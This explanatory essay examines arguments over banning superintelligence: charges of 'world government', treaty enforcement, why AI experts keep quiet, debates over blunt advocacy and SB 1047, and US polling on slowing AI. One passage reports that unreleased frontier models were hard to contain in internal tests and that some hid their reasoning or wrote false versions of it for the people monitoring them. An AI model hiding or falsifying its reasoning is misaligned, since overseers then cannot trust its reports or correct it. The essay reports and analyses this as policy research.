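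The White House had already used the word in 2025, when it said before Trump's UN speech that he would lament the damage done by "globalist institutions", according to The Republic's *Trump criticizes UN during address, says it's ignoring his peace-promoting efforts*. Clark (2026) covered the 2026 speech for the conservative site RedState under the headline "Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'".

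Careful wording evidently didn't protect the people asking for modest rules, but it still has some use, since an advocate who had called for world government would have given Trump a quotation to use. Henry Hoffmann, chair of computer science at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Trump and Guterres both "push people to pick a team" instead of discussing which controls would work.

The investor Peter Thiel has made a more elaborate argument. Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and financed J.D. Vance's Senate campaign. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the tyrant who in Christian prophecy rules the world shortly before it ends. Journalists obtained recordings, and *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, gives a fairly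 sympathetic account of the lectures.

Thiel asked how a single person could take over the whole world in one lifetime. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'*, a much more hostile account, quotes him as saying that the idea "sounds like medieval fantasy". His answer is that the person would use fear. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes a *New York Times* interview in which Thiel called one-world governance the "default political solution" people have for dangers to humanity's survival. Someone who wanted to rule the world could therefore talk constantly about Armageddon and promise "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament. Thiel says people in earlier centuries would have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but now he would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

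According to Arc Magazine, Thiel also said that the question "one world or not" is in a sense the same as "antichrist or Armageddon". The atomic scientists offered the public almost the same choice in 1946, but they presented one world as the hopeful option, while Thiel thinks both options are terrible. Apart from the theology, his argument is close to Caplan's, though Caplan told his readers not to worry about it.

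Thiel is less reliable about his opponents' views. He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said they argue for world government to stop science. Bostrom's paper reaches no verdict on world government, and it considers stronger controls partly because they might make it safe for science to continue. Yudkowsky's institute wants a treaty and would ban only some AI research. In a comment to the *Washington Post*, quoted by The Nerd Reich, Yudkowsky replied that Christian authorities from several denominations had found Thiel's view of AI regulation incompatible with conventional belief.

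Some later coverage has overstated what Thiel put in print. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents a July 2026 essay as a portrait of the Antichrist as a regulator of technology and climate. The essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things, is about what Pope Benedict XVI believed, and it mentions AI only once, in a list of things young people fear. Thiel's objections to controlling AI come from his lectures and interviews, and not all of them are based on prophecy. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* reports that he said Pope Leo XIV's calls for regulation would slow American technology and help China.

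Lichtenberg notes that Thiel is condemning the people who might regulate his companies. That is a reason to be suspicious of his theory, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about world government. A more serious complaint in the same article is that the theory prevents debate, because if regulators are serving the Antichrist, even unknowingly, nobody can discuss with them whether a particular rule is good.

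### Is a treaty really different?

Advocates usually reply that they want a treaty, and that a treaty is not a world government. The distinction is real. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists world government and strong coordination between states as separate ways to stop competition from pushing the world toward a future almost nobody wants. But the reply is much less convincing when a state refuses to sign.

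To stop an unwilling state, other states would have to discover forbidden work without its help, agree on what they had found, and make a threat serious enough that it gives in. They can already do much of this to a weak country. The UN Security Council can authorise war and impose sanctions that every member must apply, yet few people would call it a world government. So an institution can have the power to coerce some states without being a world government.

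The United States and China are harder to compel, because no one could force either to shut its data centres without risking nuclear war, and under MIRI's draft each could veto an inspection on its own soil. Each would keep the agreement out of self-interest and fear of what the other might do. An authority that could reliably overrule them would need stronger forces than theirs, perhaps including the nuclear arsenal that Bostrom mentions, which would make it a world government by almost any definition. Advocates can truthfully say that their treaty would not create a world government, but only because it could not compel the two countries that matter most.

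The reply gets weaker over time, because training an equally capable model takes less compute each year. MIRI's drafters estimate that the compute needed falls threefold annually. If that continued for ten years, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁶ ÷ 3¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the most powerful cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, could train it in about thirty hours.

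In Bostrom's terms, AI would have become less like the real atomic bomb and more like the imaginary one made of glass and a battery. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but not a few chips in an office unless they search offices. Governments would have to register even small numbers of chips and monitor what people ran on them, and each country would depend on all the others to do the same. A country that objected to such searches on principle would become a danger to the rest. Countries might still call the arrangement a treaty, but their citizens would have lost much of the privacy and independence that critics of world government want to protect.

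The trend may not continue. The draft's ban on research into cheaper training might slow it, and governments could reduce the number of chips in circulation as old ones wore out. If researchers found a way to make superintelligence safe, the halt could end before the controls became so intrusive. But a chip shortage would give anyone working in secret a strong reason to do more with fewer chips, and police would find banned research harder to detect than banned data centers.

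Some advocates conclude that governments should act soon, while the hardware is still large and easy to spot. If they are right, delay makes world government more likely, because a later agreement would have to intrude more on ordinary life. Anyone who wants the halt to last for decades faces the same problem, and should say what they would do once dangerous training became cheap, and whether they would rather end the halt than enforce it.

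### Who says it openly?

Some people do argue openly for a global authority, and academics, at least, have considered their arguments. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, reported that the idea was returning to mainstream scholarship. Its main example was Alexander Wendt, "perhaps now America's most influential" theorist of international relations, who had called a world government "inevitable". By then, universities regularly advertised posts in "global governance", a milder term that few people would have recognised ten years earlier. Some of the scholars wanted a formal world state, while others wanted something looser.

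People outside universities have been less receptive to the idea of a world government. Thiel called Bostrom one of the Antichrist's legionnaires, even though Bostrom had not recommended a world government. A researcher who saw that might reasonably avoid the subject.

Pope Benedict XVI was probably the most prominent supporter of world government this century. In his encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), he wrote that there was an urgent need for "a true world political authority", bound by law, to manage the economy, disarmament and the environment. No government acted on it. Thiel's essay for First Things presents Benedict at length as a guide to the end of the world but does not mention this passage.

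## Why do experts keep quiet about views they hold?

A researcher who never mentions world government may simply not want one. It is harder to explain why someone who says in private that they want a ban on superintelligence would refuse to sign a statement supporting it. In 2025, the organisers of one such short statement circulated it privately among people who had worked on AI safety, mostly outside the leading companies. Some agreed with the text but would not sign it, and the organisers wrote down the reasons they gave.

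### The reasons people gave

Many of the objections were about wording. Some people thought a term was ambiguous, or preferred their own way of putting the point. Others would have signed if the statement had also mentioned the danger they cared about most. Some said they could not support a permanent ban, although the statement did not ask for one. Others wanted the statement to explain how governments would eventually lift the ban.

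The organisers replied that every addition would drive away other signers, and that anyone could publish a fuller view elsewhere. But they accepted that people who felt the statement didn't reflect their views had a good reason not to sign. One reader thought the organisers had caused some of the trouble by writing the text first, and that they should have started by asking the researchers they most wanted as signers what they would sign.

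Others had no complaint about the text, but some did not want public exposure, some doubted that they were experts, and some felt that recommending a policy takes more deliberation than stating an opinion about facts. The organisers called the last concern fair, but said politicians need clear signals from experts before they take difficult decisions. If a scientist says only that AI is dangerous, a politician has to guess what should follow, and might conclude that the scientist wants more research money.

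The remaining reasons were tactical. Some people thought AI safety researchers had little political capital and should save it for a demand that governments might accept. Others wanted to wait for a catastrophe, when the public would be more willing to listen. The organisers agreed that a crisis might be the decisive moment, but said advocates could use one only if they had prepared for it. If experts stayed silent until then, opponents could keep calling a ban a fringe idea. The organisers also doubted that signing would use up any political capital, since they had strong arguments to answer anyone who attacked them.

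That last reply may be too optimistic. The atomic scientists also had strong arguments in 1946, and some of them came under suspicion of disloyalty within two years. Someone deciding whether to sign today cannot know how a future government or employer will regard the list.

The organisers paraphrased these reasons and did not count how many people gave each one. People tend to give the reason that sounds most respectable, and it is easier to tell a colleague that a word is ambiguous than to admit being afraid. The list therefore probably understates the role of fear, by an unknown amount.

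### What a job at an AI company adds

In *Safety researchers should take public stance* (2025), Bagiński and Buteau made the same request of AI company employees, who have more to lose. They asked employees who would prefer a ban to say so publicly, and asked the companies to let them. Several employees answered in the comments.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the most detailed account of the constraints. Researchers at a large company generally need permission to appear on podcasts or talk to journalists, and the press office often insists on the right to edit podcast episodes. Nanda guessed that someone who used an interview to condemn the whole industry would probably not get permission again. They would risk their job only if they kept giving such interviews after being told to stop. He was more worried about losing influence. If safety researchers embarrassed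 the company, senior managers might see all of them as troublemakers and stop listening to their advice on building AI safely.

Nanda said the public should assume that anyone who represents a large company is not fully speaking their mind. He conceded that people who watched one of his own interviews without knowing this might draw wrong conclusions from it, but he thought the risk was worth taking.

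Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, disagreed. He argued that AI companies point to their safety research to justify their work, so a safety researcher who sounds cheerful in public helps reassure people who ought to be alarmed. If a company won't let its researchers say they would prefer everyone to stop, Soares thinks they should leave and explain why. Nanda answered that a large company is a bureaucracy, and that you can infer little from a cautious press office about whether the company's engineers will listen to safety advice.

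Outsiders can't easily settle this argument, because an employee who has persuaded managers to delay a dangerous model looks much the same to them as one who has achieved nothing. Employees themselves may find it hard to judge. A former OpenAI researcher wrote that he had once believed in working quietly from the inside but had come to think it achieved little in the long run. He also described "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while he worked there. Even during a period when he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, he was scared of doing anything that might get him fired.

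The social penalty for speaking openly seems to vary by company. A researcher at Anthropic wrote that a worldwide halt of a few decades would be much better than the present course, and that people could say such things inside the company with little penalty. The researcher did not expect this to be true elsewhere.

Money and contracts can also keep people quiet. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance there, had refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity and released former employees from the promise.

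The next month a group of current and former AI company employees published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) compared their experience with earlier cases at Meta, Google and Twitter, which had hired idealistic people to build safeguards and gradually lost interest in their work. When some of those people complained publicly, the company reorganised their team.

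Employees who hold equity have a reason to be careful even without a contract that forbids criticism, because a warning that frightens investors lowers the value of their own shares. They may also not know how well their employer would protect them if they spoke up. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* points out that people choosing between employers cannot compare the whistleblower protections on offer if companies keep their policies private. Someone who resigns to speak freely loses access to the newest models, and with it much of the knowledge that made their opinion valuable.

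This last drawback has grown as the gap between public and unreleased models has widened. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026, Axios) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

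OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

Because the sources were anonymous, readers cannot tell how many employees share these fears. But some senior people at the same companies have said similar things under their own names. In September 2026 the head of alignment at Anthropic wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and quoted an essay by Amodei, the company's chief executive. This is presumably easier to say once the chief executive has said it. The anonymous sources also criticised the executives themselves.

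### How silence keeps itself going

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when people publicly express a view they don't privately hold because they expect social or professional penalties for being candid. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people deciding what to say consider whether their words will change the outcome, how others will treat them, and how uncomfortable it would be to hide what they think. One signature in support of a treaty will rarely change what governments do, so experts deciding whether to sign usually weigh the risk to their reputation against the discomfort of hiding their view.

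Soares gave the example of a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and thought the process might begin within three years.

When experts keep quiet, their colleagues may take the silence for disagreement, even if the experts have said nothing false. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think most others do not, so each has even less reason to speak.

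The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that small differences between people in this situation can greatly change what a group does. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to a petition.

Suppose 100 experts all privately support a ban. The first will sign even if nobody else has, the second needs one earlier signer, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first expert signs. The second sees that name and signs too, which gives the third the two signers they need. This continues until all 100 have signed.

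If the expert who needed one earlier signer needs two instead, the expert with a threshold of 0 still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two names, so the list stops at one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. An outsider who saw the two lists would probably conclude that one group of experts overwhelmingly favoured a ban and the other thought it absurd, although both groups hold exactly the same opinion.

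A conditional pledge can fix this. Suppose the organisers collect names privately and promise to publish them only if at least 50 people join. Fifty of the experts have thresholds of 49 or less, so each can join safely, knowing that 49 others will appear beside them. Once the organisers publish those names, the expert who needs 50 signs, then the one who needs 51, and soon all 100 have signed. In this example even a pledge by three people would be enough, because the expert with a threshold of 0 and the two with thresholds of 2 could sign together, and the rest would follow one by one.

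The organisers of the 2025 statement suggested to people who did not want to be exposed that they could sign on condition that a certain number of their peers, or particular people they named, also signed. The Anthropic researcher who favoured a long halt described a similar condition for a much greater sacrifice. This researcher would probably resign if large numbers of people at other companies felt the same way, but did not believe that they did.

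Pledges work less well when some experts really disagree with the ban. Suppose the ten experts with thresholds from 10 to 19 change their minds and will never sign. The ten with thresholds from 0 to 9 sign as before, but every other supporter needs at least 20 names, so the list stops at ten. A pledge wouldn't help. If all 90 supporters tried to sign together, each would have 89 others alongside them, which is too few for the ten whose thresholds are 90 or more. Without those ten, the next ten would have too few, and so on until only the original ten signers remained and the other 80 supporters stayed silent. But if the ten who changed their minds had been the most cautious, with thresholds from 90 to 99, the other 90 would all have signed.

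The model shows that a short list of names is poor evidence of what a profession thinks. It can't predict how a real petition will do, because organisers never know anyone's threshold and experts probably care more about who has signed than about how many.

A long list could mislead people too. One reader of *Safety researchers should take public stance* warned that if safety researchers came to expect public stances from one another, some would feel pressure to say things more extreme than they believed. That would also be preference falsification, but in the direction campaigners prefer. Another commenter thought this danger was still distant.

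### Does it pay to be blunt?

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people who worry about extinction should say so plainly, especially if they work on policy. He thinks listeners will treat an idea as embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, and are more likely to see it as an obvious and serious problem if the speaker does. He also thinks it is possible to be both blunt and polite.

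Soares also thinks that raising a milder concern in place of the real one does harm, because it uses up a meeting with a politician and may convince the politician that the milder problem is the important one. A year later, the advocate may have trouble explaining that everyone is in danger of dying.

Soares's main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he was about to publish with Yudkowsky. As far as he could recall, they had approached seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly and one, Shanahan, gave a qualified statement. The seventh said they had no time, which Soares thought might have been a polite refusal. He and Yudkowsky also got good responses from economists, scientists and entertainers they reached through distant personal connections, including Ben Bernanke, George Church and Stephen Fry.

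Seven people are too few to show much. Even if Soares and Yudkowsky had picked them at random from the whole profession, five favourable answers would be compatible with true support anywhere between about 30% and 96%. But they chose whom to approach, and some people may have agreed to look at the book because they were already interested. Soares acknowledged that few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment.

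Those who declined include the people whose public support would matter most for a treaty. Soares reported that some members of Congress had praised the book privately but that none would yet endorse it publicly. His evidence suggests that blunt language can win private agreement, but also shows that this doesn't necessarily lead anyone to speak out.

A moderator recommended *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* to other readers but, in the comments, called its argument "only moderately convincing". The moderator suspected that the publicity effort had sought strong quotations rather than a representative sample, and wanted proper research on which kinds of language persuade which audiences. Another commenter, who was involved with the book, wrote that such endorsements would have been surprising even if the team had picked only the best ones.

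Another commenter agreed that people should state their concerns plainly but thought they shouldn't treat those concerns as obvious. Listeners who don't find them obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid and hesitate to ask questions. Soares accepted that it helps to consider what a listener already believes, but he was mainly objecting to experts who get lost in their own disputes. A politician who asks how bad things are may hear an expert waver between a 25% and a 90% chance of catastrophe, and never learn that the expert would want the race stopped at either figure.

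Critics also questioned whether bluntness had caused the change that Soares saw. One thought AI's growing capabilities explained almost all of the shift in the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme. Soares answered that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that people who had spent years making the argument openly deserved some of the credit.

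One commenter, who had co-written a report mostly in 2023, remembered that year differently. The commenter recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI", and thought that pushing too hard would have been counterproductive. By 2025, in the commenter's view, honesty and effectiveness no longer conflicted. If that is right, Soares's advice was good in 2025 but might have failed two years earlier. A friend of Soares who had helped write an AI bill in California had the same reservation.

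Some evidence against the indirect approach comes from PauseAI. A person who had spent about a year there wrote that they had once hoped to recruit people through other complaints about AI and bring up the risk of extinction later. They persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share PauseAI's material, but got no response. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The writer concluded that PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it did. This is only one organisation's experience, and the artists might have ignored an appeal about extinction too.

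Bluntness can also discourage the insiders whom campaigners want to hear from. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in the same comments that advocates should call the people building advanced AI evil because, he said, nobody will believe a warning about extinction from someone unwilling to condemn those responsible. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that he was willing to talk with people who disagreed with him but would not accept comparisons with Nazis, which other commenters had made. An employee who already fears annoying the company has less reason to speak out if people outside it seem hostile too.

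### Was SB 1047 too bold or too mild?

The friend and Soares disagreed most sharply about SB 1047, a California bill meant to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Soares describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. The bill passed the State Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the State Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

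Soares had advised the drafters to write openly about extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. His friend took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since the bill was slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz objected to AI regulation because Cruz thought it would help China, and that J.D. Vance thought it would protect established companies from new competitors. Neither seemed to have understood that the purpose was to prevent extinction. Soares thought the bill's supporters were partly to blame, because people become suspicious when someone who believes everyone may die asks only for an annual report.

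He admitted that he and his friend had each taken the same events as support for the opinion they already held. In the comments, he also recalled telling the drafters that a more explicit bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he warned that hindsight might have affected his memory. If he remembered correctly, the two friends mostly agreed about what the legislature would accept, but disagreed about whether a modest law was worth having if it taught politicians to think of AI as an ordinary industry.

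One commenter asked who would have switched sides to support a stronger bill. It would have given opponents more to attack, and the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill would surely have opposed a stricter one. Soares did not name anyone, but he argued that the mild bill had also done damage, because it gave the impression that politicians would not take seriously anyone who mentioned extinction, and that safety reports were an adequate answer to the problem.

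Supporters of the bill gave another explanation in *SB 1047 our side of the story* (2024), on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Newsom had said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security. The supporters did not believe him, because they knew of nobody who had opposed the bill for being too gentle on small models. They suspected that he was listening to wealthy investors, including Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021. OpenAI, Google, Meta and other large companies also opposed the bill. Californians supported it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

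This account comes from the losing side, relies on anonymous sources, and offers no direct proof of what persuaded Newsom. If it is right, the bill's tone probably made little difference, because the investors did not object to its tone. But compromise did win support from Anthropic, which hesitated over an early version and came out in favour after the drafters took its suggestions into account. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which mainly requires large developers to be open about their safety practices. That supports the friend's view of how to get a law passed, but it does not show that such laws bring a halt any closer, which was what Soares cared about.

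### When silence means disagreement

Campaigners can be too quick to assume that experts secretly agree with them. Several of the employees who answered Bagiński and Buteau did not want a ban. One, at OpenAI, expected dangerous superintelligence to take decades and thought a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits. This employee would have supported an advance ban, but only on dangerous kinds of superintelligence. Nanda thought a general ban had no realistic chance and that governments would implement it badly. He also did not believe that making AI safe was so hard that every other plan would fail. He asked readers to consider that he might just disagree with them before they concluded that his job had corrupted him.

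Other people want AI development to slow down but distrust the available ways to slow it. One commenter on Soares's post compared the situation to Iran before the revolution, when leftists confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 25% might think many possible halts would make things worse, and so could not honestly call for a halt without specifying which kind. Another respondent thought it might be better to pause in a few years, because a pause would probably be temporary and researchers could make better use of it once they had more evidence.

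Surveys can help separate disagreement from fear of speaking out, because answers are published as totals and respondents do not have to defend them in public. If most AI researchers were hiding serious alarm about extinction, it should show up in survey results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers around the world, collected in June and July 2024. Of these, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

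The 3% figure may understate concern about extinction, since a researcher who worries most about criminals using AI may still think there is a serious chance of it. Another 4% gave answers about keeping AI under human control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. But the two groups together make up at most 7%, so the survey offers little support for the idea that AI researchers in general are secretly desperate for a ban.

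An earlier survey, conducted in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, gave a very different impression. Half of the 2,778 researchers who took part put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought the questions took a "doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build machines better than people at every task. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most researchers thought the risk was worth worrying about. The two sets of results are compatible, since a person can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still spend more time worrying about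 fraud.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstated those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have held both views. Those experts might well support more safety research but see no need for a moratorium.

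On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.6 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Field also found that the experts who worried least tended to know least about ideas in AI safety. About 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like power and their own survival. Learning about such ideas may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them.

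Preference falsification therefore seems to explain silence among safety researchers, many of whom are worried, better than silence in the field as a whole, but the evidence is weak. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited to take the surveys by O'Donovan and colleagues responded. About one in ten of those Field contacted did, including only about ten safety researchers. Neither set of results shows whether people would say the same things in public. Field asked when developers should build AGI and offered "never" as an answer. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", which is compatible with a moratorium but not with a permanent ban. There was little consensus within or between occupations.

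The answers may also be out of date. O'Donovan and colleagues collected theirs in the summer of 2024, and AI has become far more capable since. By November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills reported that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some respondents who said they were not very worried may have since changed their minds without telling anyone.

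## What do citizens want, and why do few press for it?

Most citizens don't have to worry about a press office, and they can answer polls privately. In the United States, most say AI is moving too fast, but very few go on to write to a politician or join a protest.

### How many people want AI to slow down?

In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties thought it was too quick, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

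Other pollsters with no stake in the answer got similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who said so in February at 63%, although Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The lowest recent figure is from *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), which reported in September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. In 2023 the figure was 49%, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Most of the change since then seems to have come before 2026, because AP-NORC's September result was almost the same as Pew's in February, even though AI company leaders had called for a slowdown by then.

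Fewer Americans want AI development to stop than to slow down. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll offered Americans four options for what AI companies should do about the pace of development. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also concluded that month, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

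The poll that campaigners quote most is about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, published it in October 2025. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted companies either to hold off on "superhuman AI" until someone had shown that it was safe and controllable, or never to build it. Most respondents (73%) supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed it. Only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development.

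The 64% combines the 30% who said "never" in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) with about 34% who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. FLI also read too much into the 5%. In Hardin's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), FLI's president, Max Tegmark, says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But 16% of adults in Bryson Gillette's survey were content for companies to develop superhuman AI either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes. Tegmark's 95% therefore includes the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes, as well as people with no firm view. He could reply that racing is now the companies' normal business, but the respondents may not have seen it that way.

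Respondents had also read a description of superhuman AI before they answered. It mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but it also said that such systems could outmanoeuvre human organisations and might follow expert-level AI within weeks. People who had never heard of superintelligence would need some explanation, and any explanation is likely to influence their answers.

Later polls had similar results. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64%, though two of the paper's authors work for FLI. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, September 2026) reported support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could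 Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, a polling group that generally favours regulation, tested the effect of wording directly for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by surveying 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The exact percentages deserve less trust than AP-NORC's because the respondents were volunteers from online panels, whereas AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling. But the differences between the questions are so large that this hardly matters.

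| Poll | What respondents were answering | Share for a halt or ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree: companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, autumn 2025 | How superhuman AI should be developed, from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% |
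| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

People strongly preferred the temporary ban to no regulation, but they preferred mandatory standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. The AI Policy Institute concludes that people who chose the ban were mostly objecting to having no rules. Similarly, it found that 57% wanted to ban a data centre from their area when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards.

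A supporter of a ban could fairly object to how the institute described the standards, which would require companies to stop their models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. If a standard could guarantee that, there would be little reason for a ban. MIRI and others want a ban because they think nobody knows how to meet such a standard, but voters who chose standards may have assumed that someone knows how.

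People also tend to agree with any reasonable statement a pollster reads to them, which probably helps explain the 82%. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress had its pollster ask whether AI could be dangerous in the next few years, "for instance by" making weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% said yes. Someone who thought both examples very unlikely could honestly have said yes too, because the question was only whether they could happen.

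When YouGov asked about pausing some AI development, 58–61% of respondents supported it. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked the question again, with the wording changed to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the pollster wants. It also warned that such polls may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot about something they have never considered.

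FLI's own poll contains a hint of this. In it, 64% of adults supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and even more supported regulating AI "like software". Since the two figures add up to at least 128%, at least 28% of adults must have supported both. Some of them may have wanted the pause first and the lighter rules afterwards, but others were probably approving of anything that sounded responsible.

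Poll results seem to depend less on who paid for the poll than on the choices it offered. The highest and lowest figures in the table both come from the AI Policy Institute. Independent pollsters also find very strong support for regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But campaigners cannot claim from these polls that most Americans would still choose a ban over strict rules. Support for world government in the 1940s also depended on the alternatives offered.

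### Would they accept an agreement with China?

None of these polls asked Americans about a treaty with China to ban superintelligence, so support for one has to be inferred from their answers to other questions.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options included the US government, private firms, a foreign government, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above" (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). Among people who chose one of the arrangements, the two kinds of partnership were the most popular.

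Sargent and colleagues count respondents who chose "none of the above" as having no opinion, though some of them may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. The term "multinational partnership" is also vague, so some respondents may have pictured the UN and others a group of American allies.

People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose the multinational option. In Sargent and colleagues' statistical model, each extra point on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing it over "none of the above" by about 1.23 (e^0.208). A person who gave monitoring a 10 would have nearly three times the odds of a similar person who gave it a 5. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but they were not significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership.

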